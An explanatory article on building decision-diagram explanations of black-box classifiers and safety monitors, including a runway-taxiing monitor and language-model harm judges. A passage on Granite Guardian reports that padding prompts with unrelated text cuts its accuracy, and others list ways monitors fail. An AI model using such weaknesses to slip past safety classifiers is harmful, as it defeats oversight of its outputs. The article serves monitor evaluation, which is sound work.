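# Decision diagrams as explanations of black-box classifiers and safety monitors

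## What a decision-diagram explanation is: the runway monitor

A decision diagram is a graph of questions. To classify a case, a reader answers the question at the top, follows the line marked with that answer, and repeats this until a line ends in a label such as "approve" or "deny". Chip designers began using these diagrams in the 1980s as a compact way to store logical functions. Machine learning researchers now also use them to explain classifiers, which are programs that give each input one of a few labels and are often too large for anyone to read. A diagram with three or four questions can show an engineer roughly what such a program does across all its inputs, though it will be wrong about some of them.

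In *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021) set out to explain a program that monitors an aeroplane's camera system. The aeroplane steers itself along a runway using a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than written rules. The network estimates from a camera picture how far the plane is from the centreline, and the plane has to stay within 2.5 metres of it. The monitor takes in the time of day, the type of cloud and the plane's starting position. It outputs "no alert" if the crew can trust the camera system and "alert" if they cannot.

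### The monitor and where it comes from

The second program is a safety monitor, a component that raises an alert when another component should not be trusted or allowed to act. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a 2021 white paper, gives the usual reason for having one. Engineers often cannot establish at the design stage that a learned component is safe, so they surround it with monitors and controllers that catch dangerous behaviour in operation. In the slides for their talk, Torfah and colleagues show the runway monitor selecting either a controller that relies on the camera or a safe controller, which they describe as manual control. An alert therefore requires somebody to take over the plane.

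Many monitors check a system while it runs. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a monitor as something that evaluates the running system at intervals and raises an alert when the system misbehaves. The runway monitor's inputs describe the start of a run, so its output is closer to a forecast.

Torfah and colleagues also produced this forecaster by machine learning. They collected data from 200 runs in the X-Plane flight simulator and labelled it by whether the plane went more than 2.5 metres from the centreline for more than 10 computation steps. They then trained a decision tree with more than 800 nodes on this data. Every question in a decision tree is visible, but 800 nodes are too many for anyone to take in, and they treated the tree as a black box, a model that people can query for outputs but whose workings they do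 not inspect. Their method uses only the answers to queries, so it would run in the same way on a neural network. The diagrams explain the monitor and contain no information about the inside of the camera network, although the choice of example may suggest otherwise.

Boeing developed the aeroplane's camera system, TaxiNet, as an experiment for a programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. A camera on the right wing faces forward. From each picture the network estimates the plane's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle of its heading, and a handwritten controller turns the two estimates into a steering command. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a version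 of the network with 24 layers. Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, a stricter limit than the 2.5 metres in the later example.

Fremont and colleagues tested an early version of TaxiNet in more than 4,000 simulated runs with random weather, daylight hours and starting positions up to 8 metres off the line. The plane got within 1.5 metres of the line inside ten seconds and stayed there in only 55.2% of the runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%. TaxiNet did well in the late morning and badly in the early morning. At 8 am it did much worse under dark stratus cloud than under a clear sky, and at 2 pm the reverse was true. The team suspected the plane's own shadow, which crosses the picture on clear afternoons. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. Performance depends on time, cloud and starting position, and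 the crew knows all three before the plane moves, so they are reasonable inputs for a monitor.

### One diagram, drawn three ways

Torfah and colleagues computed several diagrams for the monitor. One amounts to this rule: trust the camera system if the plane starts within 0.5 metres of the centreline, or within 2.5 metres in the morning. The rule no longer depends on cloud.

Each question in such a diagram is a predicate, meaning a question about the input that has a finite set of answers. A distance in metres becomes a predicate once someone divides it into ranges. Torfah and colleagues divide the distance at 0.5, 2.5 and 3.5 metres and the day into three parts. With these divisions, the rule fits in a small table.

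| | under 0.5 m | 0.5 to 2.5 m | 2.5 to 3.5 m | 3.5 m or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 am to noon | no alert | no alert | alert | alert |
| noon to 6 pm | no alert | alert | alert | alert |
| other hours | no alert | alert | alert | alert |

Suppose the first question is about the time of day, and each answer leads to a question about position. In the morning the first two position ranges end in "no alert", but in the afternoon only the first does. Night, meaning all other hours, has the same outcomes as the afternoon, as the two identical rows of the table show. In a decision tree only one route leads to each node, so the afternoon's position question must be copied for night. The tree then has four question nodes, one for time and three for position. A decision diagram allows several routes to lead to the same node, as long as no route forms a loop. Afternoon and night can therefore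 share one position node, which reduces the count to three. A tree is a special case of a decision diagram. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a diagram in which every node has at most one incoming edge.

Sharing saves only one node here, but a shared node can have a large piece of graph below it, which a tree would repeat for every route to that node. Sharing also makes it obvious that afternoon and night get the same treatment, which a reader of the tree could find out only by comparing two branches line by line.

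The order of the questions can matter as much as the sharing. If position comes first, three of its four ranges lead straight to a label, and the time of day matters only for starting positions between 0.5 and 2.5 metres. The diagram then has two question nodes and is a plain tree with nothing to share.

A binary decision diagram, or BDD, is a decision diagram over yes/no variables. It usually takes the variables in one fixed order and has its duplicate parts merged. To put the runway rule into this form, replace the two predicates by three yes/no questions: is it morning (M), does the plane start within 2.5 metres (B), and does it start within 0.5 metres (A)? The rule becomes

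no alert = A or (M and B).

With the order M, B, A, the BDD has three question nodes. "Yes" to M leads to B and "no" leads to A; "yes" to B ends in "no alert", and "no" to B leads to the same A node. With the order M, A, B, it has four. After a "no" to A, the morning route continues to B while the other route ends in "alert", so the two A nodes cannot merge. The M, B, A diagram also has an unnecessary step. A plane that starts more than 2.5 metres out cannot be within 0.5 metres, so after a "no" to B, the answer to A must be "no". The BDD keeps the step because its variables are formally independent, and removing it requires a constraint that rules out the impossible combination.

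### What kind of explanation this is, and for whom

The runway diagram is a surrogate, a simpler model built to imitate a black box. Its fidelity is the share of inputs, under a stated distribution, on which it gives the black box's label. This kind of explanation is post-hoc, meaning that it is produced after training and the original model stays in use. The alternative is to build a model that people can read from the start. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) does this with a perception monitor for cars made of fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true. Fidelity is not an issue there because people read the same rules that the monitor runs. Accuracy is still a problem, and the paper acknowledges that its monitor often classifies imperfectly.

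Replacing the 800-node monitor with the three-question diagram would be the better choice if the diagram did as well on real runs. But the diagram disagrees with the monitor on some inputs, and in a safety component those may be the inputs that matter. Someone would have to test the diagram as a monitor in its own right before relying on it.

The diagram also covers the whole model, whereas many other methods explain a single output by examining the model near one input. A pilot who has just had an alert at 3 pm and asks why wants that kind of explanation. A route through the diagram can also give a reason, which here is that it is afternoon and the plane is more than half a metre out. However, this is the reason for the diagram's label, and the monitor may have reached the same label through a question about cloud.

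People have wanted such summaries for decades. Craven and Shavlik argued in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996) that the designers and users of a learning system must understand how it reaches its decisions to have confidence in it. But the two groups want different things from a diagram. The engineer who maintains the runway monitor is looking for faults. If the diagram showed alerts on clear afternoons, the engineer would look at the pictures from those hours and might notice the shadow. An operator needs a rule for planning, for instance to tell whether a 2 pm departure is likely to mean manual taxiing, and can accept a few exceptions if the rule is short.

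An assessor, who must judge the monitor before anyone depends on it, can tolerate fewer exceptions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) sets out what a monitor's designers should specify for each condition it covers, including the assumption at stake, the threshold or decision rule, and the required response with its deadline. A diagram shows the decision rule on one page, where an assessor can question it, but it doesn't show the response or the deadline. If the diagram misstates the rule for one input in ten, the assessor also needs to know which inputs those are.

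### The diagram, the monitor and the runway

The diagram's label, the monitor's label and the camera system's actual reliability on the day are easy to confuse. For example, if a plane starts 2 metres out at 8 am under dark stratus cloud, the diagram gives "no alert" because it is morning and the start is within 2.5 metres. The monitor has cloud among its inputs and may well give "alert". Tests by Fremont and colleagues suggest that the camera system could do badly in these conditions. If both happened, the diagram would be wrong about the monitor's label and about the camera system's reliability. If the camera system did badly and the monitor gave "no alert", the diagram would be faithful to the monitor but still unsafe to follow.

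High fidelity puts only a loose limit on such errors. Torfah and colleagues report that this diagram matches the monitor on 90% of their sample. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor is right about the runway on 90% of the same inputs. Because there are only two labels, the diagram is right whenever it disagrees with a monitor that is wrong. Its error rate is therefore 0% if it disagrees with the monitor on exactly the inputs the monitor gets wrong, and 20% if it disagrees only on inputs the monitor gets right. The actual rate can't be determined from the fidelity score, only from runs on the runway or in a simulator.

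The monitor can also go out of date. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists stale information, wrong thresholds and incomplete coverage among the ways monitors fail. Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet, which raised the share of successful runs from 55% to 82% and removed the dependence on time of day. A monitor trained on the original version could keep raising afternoon alerts for a fault the retrained version no longer had, and a perfect diagram of that monitor would reproduce those alerts.

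Another problem is that the training labels record where the plane went, while the monitor is supposed to judge the camera system. Perception errors and failures to meet the requirement often occur together. When Fremont and colleagues repeated the failed tests using the plane's true position instead of the network's estimates, the plane met the requirement every time, so the network had caused those failures. But a perception error can also be harmless, as in the example in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) of a misclassified object that doesn't change the system's control decision.

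The diagram's boundary at a starting position of 2.5 metres may reflect the labelling rule as well as the camera. A plane that starts 3 metres out is already over the 2.5-metre limit. If the count of steps begins at once, the run may be labelled "alert" just because the plane needs more than ten steps to get back, however good the camera's estimates are. Fremont and colleagues allowed ten seconds for the return in such cases, but the labelling rule of Torfah and colleagues allows only the ten steps.

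### Origins

The method draws on two lines of work that developed separately. The first extracts trees from neural networks. Craven and Shavlik's program TREPAN queried a trained network as a black box and grew a decision tree from the answers. They already measured fidelity separately from accuracy. On a set of heart-disease records, their trees agreed with the networks on 94.1% of test cases and were right on 81.8%, while the networks were right on 84.5%. The second line of work is on binary decision diagrams (BDDs). In *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (1986), Bryant started from diagrams that Lee and Akers had introduced and popularised, and required every path to take the variables in the same order. He then removed each node whose two branches lead to the same place and merged all duplicate subgraphs. He proved that, for a given order, every logical function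 has exactly one such reduced graph, so a program can tell whether two functions are the same by comparing their graphs. Some functions still need enormous graphs, whatever the order.

Work on explanation combined the two lines of research. Researchers in credit scoring used decision diagrams to display rules extracted from neural networks, and Chorowski and Zurada (2011), in *Extracting Rules From Neural Networks as Decision Diagrams*, extracted rules from networks with logical or categorical inputs. Others compile a model's internals into a diagram that matches the model exactly. Torfah and colleagues used only queries, as TREPAN does, but searched for the best small diagrams instead of growing a single tree. Joshi and colleagues have since returned to the runway monitor, under the name AutoTaxi, with a faster search that uses trees instead of diagrams.

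## Choosing the predicates and their thresholds

Before a program can search for a diagram, someone has to choose the predicates, which are the questions the diagram may contain. This choice limits what the diagram can show. If the predicates treat 8 am to noon as one block, no diagram built on them can show that the monitor behaves differently at 8 am and at 11 am, no matter how large the diagram is or how long the program searches.

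### Features, partitions and cells

Torfah and colleagues build each predicate from two functions, a feature f that turns the black box's input into a single number and a partition b that maps that number to one of a few answers. The answer for an input x is b(f(x)), and a node with this predicate has one outgoing line per answer. The runway monitor has three predicates.

| Feature | Partition | Answers |
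|---|---|---|
| time of day | 8 am to noon; noon to 6 pm; all other hours | 3 |
| cloud | six types, from no cloud to dark cloud, each kept separate | 6 |
| starting distance from the centreline | under 0.5 m; 0.5 to 2.5 m; 2.5 to 3.5 m; 3.5 m or more | 4 |

A cell is a set of inputs that give the same answers to all the predicates, so there are 3 × 6 × 4 = 72 cells here. Two inputs in the same cell follow the same route through any diagram and get the same label. The monitor receives the exact time and position, so it can label the two inputs differently.

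A feature can lose information before any threshold is applied. The position feature is the absolute distance from the centreline, so a plane 2 metres to the left and a plane 2 metres to the right fall into the same cell. Because the camera is on the right wing, the network might be less accurate on one side than the other. If the monitor had learned such a difference, these predicates would hide it. The time thresholds may also hide a difference, because the camera system's bad early-morning runs and its good late-morning runs can both fall between 8 am and noon.

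### The highest fidelity a set of predicates allows

The loss from coarse predicates has an exact formula. Write P(C) for the probability that an input falls in cell C, and s(C, ℓ) for the share of inputs in C to which the black box gives the label ℓ. A diagram gives every input in C the same label, so it agrees with the black box on the share s(C, ℓ) of that cell, where ℓ is the label it gives. The diagram can do no better in any cell than to give the commonest label. Its fidelity is therefore at most

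ceiling = sum over all cells C of P(C) × (largest s(C, ℓ) over all labels ℓ).

A large enough diagram can reach this ceiling by testing every predicate on every path, so that each path ends in a single cell, and then giving that cell's most common label. For the runway monitor, a tree that tests time, then position, then cloud does this with 1 + 3 + 12 = 16 decision nodes. Adding more nodes can't raise the fidelity, because every path already tests every predicate.

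Adding cuts can raise the ceiling on fidelity but never lowers it. When a cut splits a cell in two, both halves can keep the old label, which leaves fidelity unchanged, or one half can take a new label that agrees with the black box on more of its inputs. If every input had its own cell, the ceiling would be 100%, but the diagram would just list all the black box's answers, so cuts are useful for an explanation only while there are few of them.

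A better feature can improve accuracy more than extra thresholds on the existing features. Joshi and colleagues explain a neural network trained on data about a balance scale, with a weight and a distance for each side, and they divide each of these four numbers into three ranges. The scale tips towards the side on which weight times distance is larger, so no single number determines the answer. Suppose that all four numbers take whole values from 1 to 5, that all 625 combinations are equally likely, and that the network has perfectly learned when to answer "left", "right" or "balanced". Counting cell by cell shows that a diagram using only these ranges can agree with the network on at most 521 of the 625 combinations, or 83.4%. A single predicate that tests whether the difference between the two products is negative, zero or positive would reach 100%.

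### A loan example

Torfah and colleagues also trained a neural network to approve or deny bank loans, using data on 100,000 invented applicants. Most applicants aged 18 to 29 were denied, as were most aged 30 to 49 with a monthly income below $6,000. Credit score and number of dependants were random. The network's behaviour should therefore change at ages 30 and 50 and at an income of $6,000. The diagram's predicates include the $6,000 threshold, but they divide age at 35 and 60. Someone explaining a real black box doesn't know its rule in advance, so a mismatch like this could easily happen in practice.

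To see the effect of the mismatch, suppose the network always follows the rule, ages are uniform over the 60 years from 18 to 77, and half the applicants at every age earn less than $6,000. Then only two combinations of age and income contain both labels.

- Applicants under 35 with at least $6,000: the network denies those in the 12 years from 18 to 29 and approves those in the 5 years from 30 to 34. The better label is "deny", which is wrong for half the applicants in 5 of the 60 years, or 4.2% of everyone.
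- Applicants from 35 to 59 with less than $6,000: the network denies those in the 15 years from 35 to 49 and approves those in the 10 years from 50 to 59. "Deny" is again the better label, and it is wrong for 8.3% of everyone.

The total loss is 12.5%, so the ceiling is 87.5%. Cuts on credit score or dependants wouldn't help, because the assumed rule uses neither. Moving the age cuts would help, as the next table shows under the same assumptions.

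| Age cuts | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 35 and 60 (Torfah and colleagues) | 87.5% |
| about 38 and 57 (equal thirds of the range) | 86.7% |
| 30 and 60 | 91.7% |
| 35 and 50 | 95.8% |
| 30 and 50 | 100% |

With age cuts at 35 and 60, the best diagram's only errors are denials of loans that the network approves. It denies loans to well-paid people in their early thirties and to low-paid people in their fifties. Someone who read the diagram to check the bank's policy would think the policy harsher than it is and would be wrong about the ages at which it changes.

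These figures are illustrative, and the real ceiling could be higher or lower than 87.5%. The real network follows the rule mostly but not exactly, because the training data contained exceptions and a network learns a boundary only approximately. Still, the example casts doubt on one step in the experiment. Torfah and colleagues calculated how many samples to draw by assuming realizability, which means that some diagram in the class matches the black box exactly. No diagram can do so when the ceiling is below 100%, and with these age cuts it is very unlikely that any diagram exactly matches the trained network.

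### Ways to set the thresholds

People chose the runway thresholds by hand. This let them use values that mean something to the reader, such as noon or the 2.5-metre tolerance, and give some predicates more weight than others. An operator can remember "within 2.5 metres" and act on it. But hand-picked thresholds reflect what people expect of the black box, and the diagram is partly meant to show where those expectations are wrong.

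Joshi and colleagues divide the range of each numerical feature, from the smallest to the largest value in the data set, into three equal parts. Features with named categories keep their categories. This rule needs no expertise, and it let them prepare many benchmarks in the same way. However, it doesn't consider where the black box changes its label, so it finds good cuts only by chance. In the loan example it does slightly worse than the hand-made cuts. It is also sensitive to extreme values. If one applicant earns $300,000 a month and all the others earn less than $20,000, the cuts fall at roughly $100,000 and $200,000, and everyone but that applicant is in the lowest range. Cuts that put equal numbers of people in each range would avoid this problem, but they also ignore the labels. If ages were uniform from 18 to 77, these cuts would be the same as the equal thirds.

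A third option is to offer several partitions of the same feature and let the solver, the program that searches for the diagram, choose among them. Torfah and colleagues do this for a network that predicts whether a theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs, will solve a given problem. The network uses two features of the problem, and each has three partitions, giving six predicates. One feature is the average length of the clauses, the separate conditions that make up the problem. The solver can split this average at 2 only, at 2 and 3, or at 1, 2 and 3.

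The two coarser partitions only reuse cuts from the finest one, so they don't raise the ceiling. They do allow simpler diagrams, because a node that needs only the cut at 2 can have two outgoing lines instead of four. Raising the ceiling requires cuts in new places. If the menu for the loan network had included age cuts at 30 and 50 as well as 35 and 60, a solver optimizing for fidelity could have selected the right ones. Adding cuts makes the search larger, though, and the solver is still limited to the cuts on the menu.

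Thresholds can also come from a model that has already learned them. In *Learning to Explain Cyberattacks*, Pereira, Moradbeikie and colleagues (2025) took them from a detector of attacks on internet-connected devices. The detector is a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the label, with 20 trees of up to 16 levels each. It classified about 91% of test cases correctly. From the trees they built a decision predicate graph. Each node is a condition from the forest, such as "at most 1.5 acknowledgement packets", and the edges show how the conditions depend on one another. They then ranked the conditions by centrality, roughly how much of the graph one can reach from a node. The graph isn't a decision diagram, despite its name, because one can't start at the top with a case and follow a single route to a label.

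The condition on acknowledgement packets ranked first. It holds for 74% of the data's flooding attacks, in which an attacker overwhelms a machine with traffic, and for only 1 to 2% of harmless traffic. Nobody had to guess the threshold, and the condition makes sense to a network engineer because ordinary connections confirm the data they receive. One could also find thresholds for a black box by querying it, training a forest on its outputs and reading off the splits. A forest trained on the loan network's outputs would probably put many of its splits near ages 30 and 50. A later section describes a related method that takes predicates from trees learned for controllers.

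The raw list of splits is hard to use directly, though. Pereira and colleagues' top conditions include three almost identical limits on header length (20.38, 21.18 and 21.58) and a limit of 398,984.47 on the variance of packet length, which few readers could interpret. Someone has to merge the near-duplicates and round the numbers, and can then use the ceiling formula to check how much fidelity is lost. Learned thresholds can also reflect quirks in how the data were collected. Pereira and colleagues point out that if the attack records covered longer time windows than the harmless ones, a condition on packet counts might reflect the window's length and have little to do with the attack.

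The right coarseness also depends on the reader. *Fanoos* (Bayani and Mitsch, 2020) lets the user ask a question about a learned model, get a description, and then request a more or less abstract one. The predicates come from a library that people write by hand, generate with a program or derive from data, for instance by defining "high" as the top tenth of the observed values. Fanoos divides the input space into boxes, calculates from the model's internals which outputs the model can produce in each box, and looks for predicates that cover the relevant boxes. A request for less abstraction usually leads to smaller boxes and more specific predicates. If no predicate fits a box well, Fanoos can print the box's numerical ranges instead, which also shows the user that the library lacks a suitable predicate.

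Bayani and Mitsch tested Fanoos on a controller that balances a double pendulum and on a model of computer processor use. In more than 130 conversations, requests for more abstraction led to shorter descriptions with fewer distinct predicates. For the pendulum, the median drop was 4.5 named predicates per request. A program generated all the user requests, so the test shows that the control works but not whether people understand the result better. Fanoos also differs from the runway method in that it needs access to the model's internals and outputs a list of logical descriptions. Adjustable coarseness would carry over to diagrams. An operator could start with two time ranges, and an engineer could ask for hourly ones.

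### How a bad choice shows

The clearest sign of a bad choice is a cell with mixed labels. An engineer can draw many inputs from one cell, query the black box on each and record the share of the most common label. If the labels are mixed, the next step is to sort the inputs by each feature in turn. In the loan example, sorting the low-paid applicants between 35 and 59 by age would show denials up to 49 and approvals from 50, which reveals the missing cut. If no sort separates the labels, the label probably depends on a combination of features, as with the balance scale, or on an input variable that no predicate uses. More cuts on the existing features would then make the diagram larger but do little for its fidelity.

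This check needs more queries than the search for a diagram does. Torfah and colleagues used 333 samples for the runway monitor in one of their settings, which is fewer than five per cell on average. Small samples make cells look purer than they are. If a cell is split evenly between two labels and the engineer draws five inputs from it, the more common label will make up 69% of the sample on average. A cell with a single sample always looks pure. An estimate of the ceiling from so few samples would therefore be too high.

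Without knowing the ceiling, it is hard to tell why a diagram disagrees with the monitor on some samples. The most accurate of the three runway diagrams that Torfah and colleagues publish agrees with the monitor on 94% of the samples. A larger diagram would help if the other 6% comes from the limit on the number of nodes, but not if it comes from mixed cells.

Checking each mixed cell as well as the total is useful because the formula gives rare cells little weight. Suppose that 1% of taxi runs start at 8 am under dark cloud, about 2 metres out, and that the monitor raises an alert in just under half of them. The best label for that cell is "no alert", which lowers fidelity by less than half a percentage point. But a reader who relied on the diagram would miss every alert that the monitor raises in those conditions. For a safety monitor, an extra cut there may be worth more than one that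 gains two percentage points of fidelity where errors are harmless.

These methods are worth combining in practice. Hand-made cuts are a good start because people can read them. The ceiling and the list of mixed cells then show where those cuts fail. A forest or a closer look at a mixed cell can suggest a new threshold, which can be rounded to a familiar number.

### Images and text

The loan and runway examples are convenient because their inputs are quantities that people already talk about. The camera network in the same aeroplane takes in pixels, and a predicate such as "is pixel 4,017 brighter than 0.6?" would mean nothing to anyone. The monitor avoids this problem because its inputs are quantities such as the weather and the time of day. In the simulator these are exact, because whoever sets up a run chooses them.

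For real-world images, a person or a second model has to supply these attributes, for example by judging whether there are shadows on the runway. The diagram relies on these labels, so any mistakes in them become part of the explanation. If the second model uses the same camera as the network under study, a dirty lens could cause errors in both.

The ceiling formula shows that these mistakes can make a predicate worthless for fidelity even when it captures the exact reason for the black box's decisions. Suppose that a black box labels a message harmful exactly when it contains a threat, and that the labeller is wrong on 10% of messages with threats and 10% of messages without them. If half of all messages contain threats, the ceiling falls from 100% to 90%, and the predicate is still very useful. If only 10% of messages contain threats, half of the messages that the labeller marks as threats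 are false alarms. The ceiling is again 90%, but a diagram that calls every message harmless also scores 90%, so the predicate does not improve fidelity.

Words are safer predicates for text in this respect, because a program can check without error whether a message contains "cut off". But words are often a poor guide to meaning. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt about how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, which a harm classifier wrongly labelled harmful. A tree over words could show that "cut off" matters, but a reader would want to know that the classifier reacts to violent imagery and gives too little weight to the cooking context.

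### Rules for a language-model judge

Gajcin and colleagues tried to use concepts to explain Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, two language models that screen text for harmful content. Such monitors increasingly replace human reviewers, and their users can't see the criteria for labeling text harmful.

The method first explains single decisions. For each possible label, a language model proposes concepts in the prompt that would support it. LIME, a standard tool, identifies the words that most influenced the classifier, and another language model discards every concept that those words don't support. The resulting explanation lists the concepts for and against the chosen label. In the fish example, the prompt is harmful because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry".

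The second stage, GloVE, condenses many such explanations into general rules. It groups similar concepts, and a language model suggests names for each group. A checking program, FactReasoner, then picks the name that follows from the most concepts in the group. The rules have the form "harmful if A, despite B or C". Gajcin and colleagues compared these rules with GELPE, an earlier method that learns a decision tree over words. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each explanation matched the classifier, on seven sets of test prompts.

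| Test set | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: word tree | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: word tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88 | 61 | 93 | 97 |
| BeaverTails | 71 | 71 | 73 | 73 |
| HarmBench | 98 | 34 | 97 | 99 |
| OpenAIMod | 83 | 71 | 57 | 68 |
| SafeRLHF | 84 | 56 | 70 | 61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95 | 22 | 97 | 99 |
| XSTest | 74 | 52 | 60 | 63 |

For Granite Guardian, the concepts do better than the words on six sets and tie on the seventh. For LlamaGuard, the word tree is ahead on five, but some of its lead is probably misleading. On XSTest it matches LlamaGuard in 63% of cases but has an F1 score of only 0.08, against 0.66 for GloVE. F1 stays low when a method misses most cases of the class in question, so the tree apparently gives almost every case the same label. With two labels, always giving the more common one matches at least 50% of cases, so GloVE's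 57% on OpenAIMod is also a weak result.

The checking step mattered a great deal on some datasets. Without FactReasoner, fidelity to Granite Guardian fell from 88% to 5% on AgentHarm and from 99% to 0% on SimpleSafetyTests. Removing it had mixed effects for LlamaGuard, with fidelity rising on two datasets. The full method's score for Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod is 83% in the main results but 74% in this comparison, so differences of a few points probably mean little.

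In another test, Gajcin and colleagues reworded prompts and found that the rules kept their accuracy better than the classifiers did. They count this as robustness, but the rules are supposed to describe the classifiers, including their weaknesses. When the researchers surrounded OpenAIMod prompts with unrelated text, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while that of the rules rose by 4. If the two were about equally accurate before the change, as they were on the full data set, they must have disagreed on roughly a third of the altered prompts. A reader of the rules would not learn that padding a prompt with irrelevant text can change the classifier's answer.

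The rules did little to help people understand the classifier either. Eighteen of the researchers' colleagues each saw one of the two kinds of explanation and predicted the classifier's label for ten XSTest prompts. Those who saw GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and those who saw the word tree's explanations 58%, which is not a significant difference. However, the GloVE group rated its explanations as more useful. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the rules.

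GloVE outputs a set of rules and GELPE outputs a tree, so neither produces a decision diagram with shared nodes. In October 2025 Gajcin and colleagues believed their method was the first of any kind to explain a language-model judge as a whole, which suggests that nobody had published a decision diagram of one by then. GloVE's concepts could serve as yes/no predicates for such a diagram, but they would need to be clearly distinct from the label. GloVE merges concepts into broader ones, so it could produce one like "dangerous request", and a language model would then have to decide whether a prompt contains a dangerous request. The diagram might reach high fidelity with that single predicate, but only because the language model would be acting as a second harm classifier.

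## Querying the black box and measuring fidelity

Once the predicates are chosen, we can measure a diagram's fidelity by sampling inputs, labeling them with the black box, and counting how often the diagram gives the same label. The usual definition of fidelity, as in *Concept Tree* (2019), a paper on surrogate decision trees, doesn't specify which inputs to use, and that choice can affect which diagram scores highest.

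### Where the queries come from

Suppose the runway monitor raises an alert whenever a run takes place at night (outside 8 am to 6 pm) or starts 2.5 metres or more from the centreline. An engineer wants to compare two very small diagrams, one that checks only the starting position and one that checks only the time. The position diagram gives "alert" for starts 2.5 metres or more from the centreline, so it misses night runs that start closer. The time diagram gives "alert" at night, so it misses daytime runs that start 2.5 metres or more out.

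The engineer could take the queries from the airport's records, draw them uniformly from all possible inputs, or reuse a simulator's settings. Fremont and colleagues' simulated tests of the camera system covered daylight hours and starts up to 8 metres out, so the simulator row below uses similar limits. The table assumes that time and position are independent.

| Source of queries | Night runs | Starts 2.5 m or more out | Fidelity of position diagram | Fidelity of time diagram |
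|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport records | 10% | 2% | 90.2% | 98.2% |
| Uniform over 24 hours and 0 to 8 m | 58.3% | 68.8% | 81.8% | 71.4% |
| Simulator, 8 am to 6 pm, 0 to 8 m | 0% | 68.8% | 100% | 31.3% |

The time diagram scores higher than the position diagram on the airport's records because planes there rarely start far from the line. The position diagram scores higher on the other two, but its perfect score in the simulator is the most misleading number in the table. The simulator never runs at night, so it never tests half of the monitor's rule.

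Each of the six figures is correct for its own distribution, so a report should state the distribution alongside each fidelity score. An operator planning tomorrow's departures should use the airport's records. An assessor has reason to prefer more uniform sampling, because the airport's records contain few examples of unusual conditions. If a condition occurs in 1% of runs, a sample of 333 runs will include about three with that condition.

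Torfah and colleagues query the black box on random samples from its input space and need no access to its training or test data, which helps when the owner won't release the data. But many points in an input space can be unlike any input the system receives in use. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) instead fits a mixture of Gaussians, a sum of bell-shaped clusters, to the available data and draws from it as many new inputs as needed, which roughly resemble the old ones. The decision trees extracted this way had higher fidelity on the test set than trees from CART, a standard tree-learning program, on every problem in the paper. The mixture still reflects gaps in the data, so if the records contain no night runs, few of the generated inputs will be night runs.

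Engineers can often reuse one set of queries for several distributions. Let a(C) be the share of queries in cell C on which the diagram agrees with the black box, and let P(C) be the probability of that cell under the distribution of interest. Then

fidelity = sum over all cells C of P(C) × a(C).

Moving from the simulator to the airport means keeping the values of a(C) and replacing the simulator's probabilities with the airport's. This works if inputs within each cell are distributed the same way in both settings. It fails for cells with no queries, where a(C) is unknown. In the example, these include every night cell.

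Counting the paths that queries take through a diagram reveals some of these gaps. *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2021) uses surrogate trees built by TREPAN, which agreed with their black boxes on about 92% of test inputs on average. The paper counts all the paths in each tree, those that the test inputs follow, and those that artificially generated inputs follow. If no test input follows a path, the label at its end could be wrong without affecting the fidelity score. Counting paths can't reveal a question missing from the diagram, though. In the example, the daylight queries follow every path through the position diagram and still miss the night rule.

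How well a monitor performs depends on the test inputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) compares monitors for a vision system that helps aircraft land. One monitor rejects images that look unlike the training data. In the first experiment, it made the system about as safe as other monitors did, with far fewer unnecessary interruptions. On images with added corruptions, it triggered under most types of corruption and lost that advantage.

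### When one error is worse than the other

Fidelity counts every disagreement equally. If a monitor raises an alert on 5% of runs, a diagram that consists of the single label "no alert" has 95% fidelity, although it misses every alert.

This problem shows up in recall and precision. Recall is the share of the monitor's alerts that the diagram also gives, and precision is the share of the diagram's alerts that the monitor also gives. The table compares three invented diagrams on 1,000 runs, of which the monitor labels 50 "alert". An extra alert is one that only the diagram gives.

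| Diagram | Alerts matched | Alerts missed | Extra alerts | Fidelity | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0% | undefined |
| Selective | 25 | 25 | 5 | 97% | 50% | 83% |
| Cautious | 45 | 5 | 75 | 92% | 90% | 37.5% |

The cautious diagram has the lowest fidelity and the highest recall. Most people who rely on the monitor for safety would prefer this diagram to the silent one. Whether they would also prefer it to the selective one depends on how much trouble an extra alert causes them.

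Torfah and colleagues let the user express that judgement by giving each sample a weight, which can depend on both the input and the black box's label. The search maximises the total weight of the samples on which the diagram matches the black box. Ordinary fidelity, the measure they used in their experiments, is the special case in which every sample has weight 1.

If each run with an alert has weight w and every other run has weight 1, the total weight of the errors is 50w for the silent diagram, 25w + 5 for the selective one and 5w + 75 for the cautious one. With w = 1, the selective diagram is best. The cautious diagram overtakes it when w exceeds 3.5, meaning that a missed alert counts more than 3.5 times as much as an extra one. With w = 10, the weighted scores are 66% for the silent diagram, 82% for the selective one and 91% for the cautious one.

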